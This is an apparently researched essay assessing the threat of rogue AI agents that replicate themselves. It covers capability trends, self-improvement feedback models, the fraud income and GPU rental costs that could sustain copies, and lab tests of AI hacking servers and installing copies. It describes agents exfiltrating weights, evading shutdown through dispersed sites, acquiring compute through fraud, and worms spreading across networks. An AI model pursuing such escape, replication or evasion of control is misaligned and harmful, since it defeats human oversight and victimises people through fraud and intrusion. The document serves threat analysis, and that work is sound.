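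Task length in minutes is easy to understand, but equal multiples of it are not equally hard steps for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming equal steps. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But the best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may result from measuring progress in minutes.

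The choice of scale also affects the argument that progress is already leveling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. They minimized the error in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. With error measured in minutes, a ten-minute error counts equally for a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a three-hour horizon, so the newest models largely determine the curve.

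Later data contradict this particular curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve should have leveled off at around 200 minutes. A few months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is twice that level.

That doesn't rule out a later ceiling. METR points out that tiny differences in the early part of an S-curve can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues also offer a model in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for training models to reason step by step. In this model, exponential progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs replace older ones whose gains have leveled off. They put the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.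 *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, also forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) took up a sizable share of compute spending. Spending on it could then no longer grow much faster than the total.

Time horizons can't test these predictions, because the measurements became unreliable at about the predicted time. A different test gives some evidence against a plateau in base models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That forecast was too low by years, although the new estimate is imprecise because Astra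 solved nearly all of the tasks, and training for written reasoning may also have improved its performance without it.

### How steady progress can produce a sudden threat

An AI agent can go from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it while its reliability on each step improves steadily. If a task requires 20 correct steps, and each has the same independent chance p of success, the agent completes the task with probability p^20. That probability is about 1% when p is 80%, 36% when p is 95%, and 82% when p is 99%.

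The next table applies this to the simplest population model, in which agents work alone. It assumes that each success adds one agent and that the population loses 20% of its members per interval.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 | Change in population per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | −19% |
| 90% | 12% | −8% |
| 95% | 36% | +16% |
| 99% | 82% | +62% |

The population starts to grow when per-step reliability passes about 92%. Improving an agent's reliability from 90% to 95% turns a shrinking population into one that doubles in under five intervals, though the change might seem minor to someone who tested only single steps. Success at replication in the laboratory has also risen sharply between model generations.

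If each new generation of models halved the failure rate per step, starting from 20%, the chance of completing a 20-step task would rise from 1% to 12%, 36% and then 60% over three generations. Agents can improve even faster if they notice their mistakes. One chance to retry each failed step raises reliability per step from 80% to 96%, which raises the chance of completing all 20 steps from 1% to 44%.

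Actual success rates change more gradually than this. If Opus 4.6 had a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. On METR's fitted curve, the 80% horizon is just over one hour, so success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. One reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A new model is therefore likely to make some attacks suddenly practical while others remain impractical. Gradual change in the average success rate is limited reassurance for defenders, because an agent that can choose its targets needs only one working route.

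Testers would have trouble anticipating the change. The difference between 95% and 99% reliability matters enormously for long tasks, but METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and it has 228 tasks in total.

### A model of AI improving AI

The feedback argument concerns software, meaning the methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Let S be the level of software and L the amount of research effort. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

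dS/dt ∝ L^λ × S^(1−β)

λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Substituting S for L and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

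(dS/dt)/S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each doubling is quicker than the last. The table shows four successive doublings, in months, when the first takes a year:

| Regime | Example | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
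|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 33.9 | 86.9 |
| Exponential | λ = 1, β = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Accelerating | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 30.7 |

In the accelerating case, the equation reaches infinity after 41 months. Real growth cannot be infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, must slow it before then. The slowing case does not guarantee safety, because software still becomes 16 times as efficient in just over seven years without any extra chips or human researchers.

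The table also shows why it would be hard to tell which regime applies. The three cases are identical for the first year, and the slowing case falls clearly behind only late in the second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about a similar model, in which self-amplifying growth can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and fast progress can occur without self-amplification.

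Full automation is an extreme assumption. If human researchers still do part of the work, research effort might grow only in proportion to S^a, with a between 0 and 1. The exponent in the growth rate then becomes aλ − β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, growth accelerates only if a is above one half. Laboratories could raise a above one half by handing more of their work to existing models, without any sudden jump in capability. *Recursive Criticality* adds that when organizations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organization is.

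Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in effect assumes the accelerating case. Cunningham and colleagues reject the inference because diminishing returns or bottlenecks can prevent an explosion even if AI does all the research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast anything grows.

### Which regime holds?

Past data suggest that software progress would slow down if it were driven only by earlier software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies that reach this conclusion, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. It is still unclear whether AI now contributes enough to research to change this result.

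Their own calculation has three steps. First, software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so in the long run a 1% increase in effort has led to about a 1% increase in efficiency. Second, doubling efficiency should add about 4.5 points to the ECI, the same as doubling compute. Third, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, because doubled effort eventually doubles efficiency again. This requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%.

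They estimate the actual figure at no more than 9%. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model released with the company's coding tool in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. By this estimate the loop is in the slowing regime, and growth in staff and compute keeps progress going. The feedback still helps, because at 9% per point, every 1% that a laboratory adds to its research effort by other means would eventually become about 2.3% if all the figures stayed the same.

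This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs:

- Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.
- They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.
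- An average can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last six of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 26%, well above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising, which makes the third possibility the most worrying. In a July note from METR (2026), two of them considered the arguments that an acceleration would fizzle out. They found none of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

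The laboratories' own figures show AI use rising rapidly, but they mostly measure activity. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool. The amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

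A laboratory could write eight times as much code without making discoveries any faster. Spending on agents is slightly better evidence because it suggests that researchers find them worth using, but it doesn't show how much the agents speed up research. Self-reports of productivity are also risky evidence. A 2025 study led by Joel Becker found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

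Anthropic measured research skill more directly by comparing the choices that Claude and human researchers made at decision points in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence that Claude's judgment is improving, although Anthropic was testing its own models and making better decisions is only one part of a research project.

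### Limits on compute, experiments and useful research

The most serious objection is that software progress may depend on growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of software and compute. Better software stops helping once it catches up with the available compute, however many AI researchers are working on it. They also suggest that developers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, because they expected ever larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, developers might look for other methods and find them. The evidence they cite does not settle whether such methods exist.

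Slow and expensive experiments could also hold back an AI workforce. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory training, and 10% for final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a thousand AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Better researchers could partly make up for this by choosing experiments well or running smaller ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the only attempt to estimate how far extra research labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

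AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would fall only by half. The spurt of progress would be short unless AI could also improve the other process.

Tests on real research problems have produced mixed results. According to The Decoder, METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the optimized code and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the laboratories' own tests, recent models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours to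 work on an optimization problem but often failed at complex debugging. These results suggest that AI systems cannot yet replace researchers. They are weaker evidence against a future feedback loop, because the contest code had few easy gains left after so many improvements and the models in these tests are not the newest.

Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first in narrow skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. This would limit the effect on the wider economy, where success is often hard to define. The limit offers less protection against the threats considered here, because it is also easy to check whether a hacking attempt has gained access to a machine. A narrow acceleration could therefore improve the skills needed for replication long before it produced a generally capable AI scientist. Open-weight models would probably gain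 the same skills some months later.

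## Estimates of the money and computing power that could sustain growth

According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Google DeepMind and other AI researchers introduced the term "self-proliferation" in 2023 for a loop in which AI systems earn revenue, use it to acquire resources, and run more copies of themselves. The objection to premise 2 is that this loop must eventually run out of income or hardware, so the scale of the threat depends heavily on whether growth stops at a few hundred copies or a few million.

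### METR's chain from escape to harm

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) examines each step of the growth loop. A capable model first spreads beyond its developer's control, such as through an open release or theft. Agents running the model then earn money, use it to acquire hardware and avoid shutdown, until there are enough of them to do large-scale harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this process.

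To estimate income, METR looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. It estimated that AI agents with 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The market is certainly large enough, but the 5% share is an assumption. Agents would have to take it from experienced human criminals while banks and companies adapted to the agents' methods.

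*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a more ambitious comparison with North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. But an escaped agent has no state to protect it from being caught, as North Korea can protect its hackers from arrest. Spending the money might be easier than getting it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources.

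METR thought that agents seeking hardware could probably get past basic identity checks by acting through companies. They could also buy gaming chips from retailers, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the compute then used for inference (running a trained model). METR also consulted experts about shutting such agents down and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of a network of small, scattered sites. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* likewise warns that a dispersed population has no single off switch. METR's conclusion depends heavily on the agents being competent, though, since a mistake shared by all the copies could expose many sites at once.

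METR nonetheless gave the threat lower priority than others because it was unclear how much replication would add to the danger from rogue agents. This doubt applies to premise 4. A model that can run a criminal business and hide from the police may already be dangerous in small numbers.

### What a given income can rent

Suppose that all the copies together can earn $1 billion a year, and that a server with eight processors costs $16 an hour. Running the server all year costs about $140,000, so the income sustains about 7,100 servers. In general:

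number of servers = annual income / (8,760 × hourly cost of a server)

The $16 figure matches prices at the start of 2026, when an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, rented for just under $2 an hour, according to the technology site Digital Citizen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the price in actual transactions at $2.74 by mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table shows how many eight-chip servers different incomes would sustain at these prices.

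| Annual income of all copies | H100s in January, $16 an hour | H100s in October, $22 an hour | B200s in November, $76 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 710 | 520 | 150 |
| $1 billion | 7,100 | 5,200 | 1,500 |
| $10 billion | 71,000 | 52,000 | 15,000 |

One server can run many instances of a model, because it can handle many requests at once using the same loaded weights. At ten instances per server, 7,100 servers run 71,000 instances, and at 100 per server they run 710,000. Population figures therefore mean little without a stated model size. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) avoids this problem by defining an instance as a fixed amount of compute, so one large model counts as several instances.

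The calculation also treats the $1 billion total as fixed, so each new copy lowers the average income of the others. With 1,000 servers, each could take in up to $114 an hour, about seven times its cost. With 7,100, each takes in $16, which just covers the rent. Growth would therefore slow before the population reached the ceiling, roughly as in the logistic equation. But the total might change, since more capable agents could find new victims and repeated frauds would make existing victims more careful.

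### How quickly income becomes more copies

The same prices help determine the doubling time. If each server makes a profit of π dollars an hour and adding a server costs D dollars up front, the number of servers grows at a rate of π/D per hour while those figures hold, doubling about every 0.69 × D/π hours.

At October's H100 price, a server that brings in $42 an hour would leave the agents $20 after rent. If providers asked for a week's rent in advance, D would be about $3,700, and the number of servers could double in just over five days. Growth would be much slower if the agents bought servers. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists eight-H100 servers at $250,000 to $320,000. At $285,000, with electricity at $2 an hour, the doubling time would be nearly seven months. A population of agents that can rent servers can thus grow on something like the fast schedule, but defenders have months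 to respond if it has to buy them.

Growth is also very sensitive to server rent. A server that brought in $20 an hour would have made a profit of $4 an hour in January and a loss of $2 an hour in October. The population would have gone from growing to shrinking without any change in the agent or the defenders.

Agents could avoid this problem by stealing compute, but they would need to find machines where their work went unnoticed, which may be harder when chips are scarce. According to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese report on Nvidia's November earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress said the computing capacity Nvidia had supplied to cloud companies was fully in use. An agent running on a fully used server slows a paying customer's work, which gives the customer a reason to complain.

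### Hardware and prices in late 2026

Far more suitable chips exist than a criminal income could rent. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) used a model that fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and estimated the supply of such chips at 15 to 20 million data-center chips. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales, so the paper based this estimate on about $472 billion of data-center revenue over four fiscal years and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip.

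The top of that range looks high, since dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from products other than 80 GB chips. But the exact number hardly matters, because the 7,100 servers in the example use about 57,000 chips, less than half a percent of even 12 million. Stealing the use of 1% of 15 million chips would be worth $3.6 billion a year at October's H100 price, more than three times the income in the example.

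Chips that exist are not always available to rent. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the market research firm SemiAnalysis, compares trying to rent a cluster with trying to buy drugs. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a version with more memory. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report based on the same data provider, gives 54% and 143%. Although the figures differ, both reports show a market in which sellers can choose their customers. A buyer with no credit history and an unusual explanation for needing the chips would probably be among the last to get them.

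Older chips are an exception to the shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices from 75 providers. The median for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes monthly, so these are not prices for identical products, but they suggest that a population running small models on old hardware would have avoided most of the price increase. Some small models already run on household devices.

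Rent is also not the only thing that determines the cost of a copy. Kress said that the price of AI tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, had fallen by nearly 60% since May even as chips became more expensive to rent. If the cost of running a model fell as much as the token price, the same income would support up to two and a half times as much AI work as in the spring. The maximum number of copies that a given income could support therefore probably rose during 2026, even though the maximum number of servers fell.

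### The dispute on LessWrong

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people concerned about AI were neglecting the threat. The post was part of a debate on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, about whether the threat matters. Segerie reasoned that the number of agents would grow roughly exponentially if each could continuously earn the price of the chip it runs on, which he set at $1 an hour for illustration. He expected the number to level off, but thought the population could then persist like an endemic virus, because it would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

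The first disagreement was about buying compute. One critic conceded that the crimes would be hard to stop but thought it would be relatively easy to stop the proceeds from being spent on compute. Others replied that this would mean controlling every sale and rental of ordinary AI servers worldwide. One participant had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without an identity check.

That anecdote shows how loose the controls were in 2024, but they might not stay that loose once governments had a reason to tighten them. Nvidia's recent behavior gives the critic some support. The company told data-center and cloud partners worldwide to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by IT之家. If Nvidia can impose that condition, it could presumably require identity checks too. But the rule applies only to future contracts,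 and Nvidia has no similar control over chips that people already own.

The participants also asked whether a stolen frontier model would fit on hardware that a rogue agent could get. One guessed that the weights might take up 5 terabytes even after compression. An eight-H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy would need 8 to 12 servers. Renting them at October's prices would cost $1.5 million to $2.3 million a year, compared with $24,000 for a model that fits on one chip. Four B200 servers would now be enough, but they would cost more to rent.

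Splitting a model across servers can also be slow. Another participant estimated that a 10-terabyte model on 20 servers, with ordinary data-center connections between them, could produce about 15,000 tokens per second. If each agent needs 50 tokens per second, that is enough for 300 agents, or 15 per server, and the $1 billion income would sustain about 107,000 agents. If the 20 servers were in different countries, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each pair, a single token would take about a second. It would therefore be hard to hide the hardware in many places and still run the largest models on it. Small models don't have this problem, which is one reason to expect a dispersed population to be less capable than the best models of its time.

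The deepest disagreement was about whether rogue agents would stay relevant. The critic argued that they would be busy evading human countermeasures and would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with much less compute. Meanwhile, companies would be running millions of copies of possibly misaligned models on sensitive work, including AI research. In the critic's view, those models would be much better placed to take over than agents outside the laboratory.

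Those who replied mostly defended a narrower claim, that rogue agents might steal the laboratories' progress instead of reproducing it, or catch up if the laboratories slowed down for safety reasons. The second possibility would make slowing down less attractive. One participant suggested that agents good at hacking might control more compute than the laboratories, but gave no evidence. Another thought that rogue agents of roughly human ability could be hard to eliminate, but explicitly declined to claim that they would get even 5% of the world's AI chips. On the numbers above, $1 billion a year would get them less than 0.5%.

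The critic is probably right about the race to build more advanced AI, but a rogue AI population that lost that race could still commit fraud and carry out ransomware attacks.

Another objection from the discussion is that competition would leave rogue agents no profit. Companies can run AI agents under human control and let them rent more servers whenever business is good. Competition among these companies would push the price of AI services down toward the cost of compute, and a rogue agent also has the expense of hiding. In 2026, tokens became cheaper while chips became more expensive, which looks like this kind of squeeze, although better software and newer chips could also explain the fall in token prices. The objection applies well to agents that earn money from freelance work, but much less to agents that steal, because legitimate companies don't compete for the proceeds of fraud.

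### The ceiling in the rogue replication timeline

Alvin Ånestrand's rogue replication timeline for *AI 2027* also describes how a large population of rogue AI agents might support itself. In this scenario, people release most of the agents deliberately, usually with some cryptocurrency to get started. In November 2026, there are about 100,000 instances. Of these, 70% focus on making money, and many send part of it to the people who released them. Another 20% work in cyberwarfare and begin with a state's resources. Only 3%, or about 3,000, have destructive goals, partly because governments hunt those first. Many of the others still commit crimes for money.

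The scenario also shows why controls on compute might partly fail. A cloud provider notices customers who are probably rogue AIs. Reporting them could get its equipment confiscated, so the provider or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access instead. Although the scenario is fictional, the incentive is realistic, especially for a small provider.

In a comment on the scenario, Ånestrand estimated a maximum of a few million instances, because a model with roughly human-level ability at many tasks needs too much compute to run more. Even that may be too high for the model he has in mind. One reader recalled that the leading company in the original *AI 2027* scenario has about 15% of the world's AI compute, enough for about a million copies of that model. A million rogue copies, the timeline's figure for early 2027, would therefore need as much compute as that company has. If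 the world has 15 to 20 million chips, that share would cost roughly $54 billion to $72 billion a year at October's H100 price, far more than any criminal income discussed here. The timeline's early figure of 100,000 copies is easier to defend, since they would need a tenth as much compute and the first agents run a smaller model.

### Which limits bind early and which bind late

Whether a population of ten copies can grow depends on whether each copy earns more than it costs to run, whether anyone will rent servers to it, and whether it can work long enough without a serious mistake. The last condition is demanding. Grey and Segerie cite METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. A person who releases agents deliberately can ease the first two conditions by paying for the first servers and renting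 them in their own name, so those agents face much weaker early limits than an agent that escapes with no money.

The available income starts to limit growth when copies compete for the same victims. If that income totals $1 billion a year, this happens at thousands of servers, or tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of instances. Access to chips could limit growth sooner if cloud providers tightened their checks, but the total stock of chips would become a limit much later. Larger groups also attract more attention. A group that spends $1 million a year on servers might pass for a small company, but one that spends $1 billion is among the larger customers in the market and has to explain where the money came from.

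The limits that income and hardware set on growth can both rise. Nvidia's annual data-center revenue grew thirteenfold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, so the stock of chips is expanding quickly. Cheaper inference also lets the same income support more copies. If the cost of running a given model fell by 60% twice, an income that supported 100,000 copies would support 625,000. A population funded by theft would keep most of that gain, but one funded by freelance work would gain much less, because its legitimate competitors would have the same savings and cut their prices.

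## Laboratory tests of AI systems copying themselves

Money and hardware limit an AI population only if its members can copy themselves. The population models represent that ability with q, the probability that an attempt to add a member succeeds, and τ, the average time an attempt takes. Laboratory tests now give rough values for both, but only on networks that researchers built and filled with weak targets.

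### From separate skills to whole copies

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. They divided autonomous replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the developer's environment, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the components, but the team judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

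Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. The measure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, so an agent with only a 7% chance per attempt would pass about half the time. The score therefore overstates how well an agent would do in a real break-in, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

AISI reported that models were good at obtaining compute, for example by navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to set up copies on other machines and to keep access to them. It also warned that a model could pass every component task and still fail to replicate from start to finish.

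Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested whether AI systems could make complete, working copies of themselves. In their 2025 study, 11 of 32 systems did so without human help. A system built on a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded 70% of the time. But the researchers gave the systems access to the copy's destination, so they didn't have to break in. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of an earlier Fudan paper, accepts that the agents in that paper copied themselves to another file system and adapted when they hit errors, but points out that they did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which also requires an agent to earn money and acquire computing power.

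Three studies from 2026 go further by testing whether a new copy, or an agent working from a new machine, can continue the process. Two of them also include the break-in.

### Breaking into a server and installing a copy

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research started an agent on one machine and told it to take over a second, which ran a web application with a single planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, transfer a model and its agent software, and start the model on the second machine. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

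The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their headline results therefore measure how well they can set up a different, weaker model.

The table shows how far the runs got, leaving out those in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Transferred the weights | Produced a working copy |
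|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 took control of the target in every run, so the rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 came entirely from moving the model and getting it to work. The targets were too easy to show whether the Claude models had improved at hacking. The rise is too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models also improved sharply, from no working copies in 132 runs with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4.

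Many of the failures look fixable. When an open-weight model took control of a target but didn't finish copying itself, it was usually because the agent ran out of working memory for text or the transfer timed out. Palisade used general-purpose agent software and did not tune it or train any model for the task, so a determined attacker could probably do better against the same targets.

The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each of the three targets with a different security flaw, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction. The model broke into the second machine and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Nobody intervened until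 the team ended the experiment, when the last copy was still running.

One completed chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would work. At the 33% success rate from the single-hop runs, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first hops, 9% of second hops and 6% of third hops. The targets at each hop had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that later copies were less capable.

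Palisade acknowledges that its targets were much easier to attack than real ones. They had no web application firewall, no limits on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also received the target's address. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a server that it could reach, break into and use to run a model, and Palisade considers this search the likely main bottleneck.

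### A worm on a simulated company network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and partner institutions, describes a test in which agents had to choose their own targets. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and planted common real-world weaknesses in them. They then released an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and uses a language model to work out how to attack each one.

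The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with no human guidance. On average, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It kept copying itself for an average of 5.1 generations, and for seven in some runs, which is more than Palisade tested.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time. Most of Palisade's models had far lower success rates, but many of the worm's copies were simpler. If the machine had a suitable AI chip, the worm installed its language model there. If not, it installed only the agent software, which sent requests to a model running on another hijacked machine. This let the worm spread to cheap devices that could never run the model, but shutting down one machine with an AI chip could also disable the copies on several others. Since agents that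 act as one system count as one member of an AI population, the population was probably smaller than 20.4.

Guan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on a single chip, although earlier studies had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of attack. Guan and colleagues suggest that small models can reason well enough but lack detailed technical knowledge, which their software supplied when needed. In some cases, the worm read public notices about vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, after the model's training data ended, and it worked out how to exploit three of these vulnerabilities. A worm with this ability could exploit flaws its makers did not know about.

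The result therefore measures a model together with software that experts built around it. Criminals would have to build something similar, which is a real obstacle, but only for the first group, because software is easy to share. The researchers withheld their code and many details for this reason. They also left out features that would help the worm hide, so the experiment did not test how well a stealthy version would survive.

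### Small models on household devices

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, asked whether AI could spread without data centers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported on October 12 that small models might be months away from copying themselves across devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. The researchers tested the parts of this process separately.

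The team first tested whether cheap devices could run a model by connecting 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and running a 26-billion-parameter model across them. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, each box had only 1 to 4 GB of memory, so the model needed all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a task that required an agent to write 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

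The team then tested whether a small model, with 9 billion parameters, could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from small developer boards to Mac computers and data-center chips. Its success rate also improved when copies left notes for the next generation. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports a rate of 45% in the first generation and up to 84% in later ones. The agents improved by pooling experience, without any change to the model, which is direct but limited evidence for one of the feedback links in premise 1.

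For the full cycle, the researchers used eight simulated Android devices in a sealed-off network and left access to them open, so the agents did not have to break in. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on each device. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the cycle without GLM-5.2 directing it. The others could ask a larger model for help but did not use that help effectively.

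Only a model far too big for the devices could complete the process. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that nobody has a full rogue replicator yet, and they call the results of the simplified test an upper bound because the test left access open.

They also estimated how large such a population could become, using Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, as a guide. According to Centrum.cz, a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies, with the computing power of at most 40 H100 chips. Renting 40 H100s at October's prices would cost just under $1 million a year. Someone spending $1 billion a year could rent 5,200 servers, with about a thousand times as much computing power. A worm on household devices might therefore be very hard to remove but have little computing power for work that needs a lot of reasoning. It could do more harm by using the devices directly, for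 example to flood websites with traffic.

### How fast the copies would double

To compare the studies, suppose that every attempt takes the same time τ, that a successful one adds one copy, and that no copies disappear. With a success probability of q, the population multiplies by 1 + q in each round, which gives:

doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln(1 + q)

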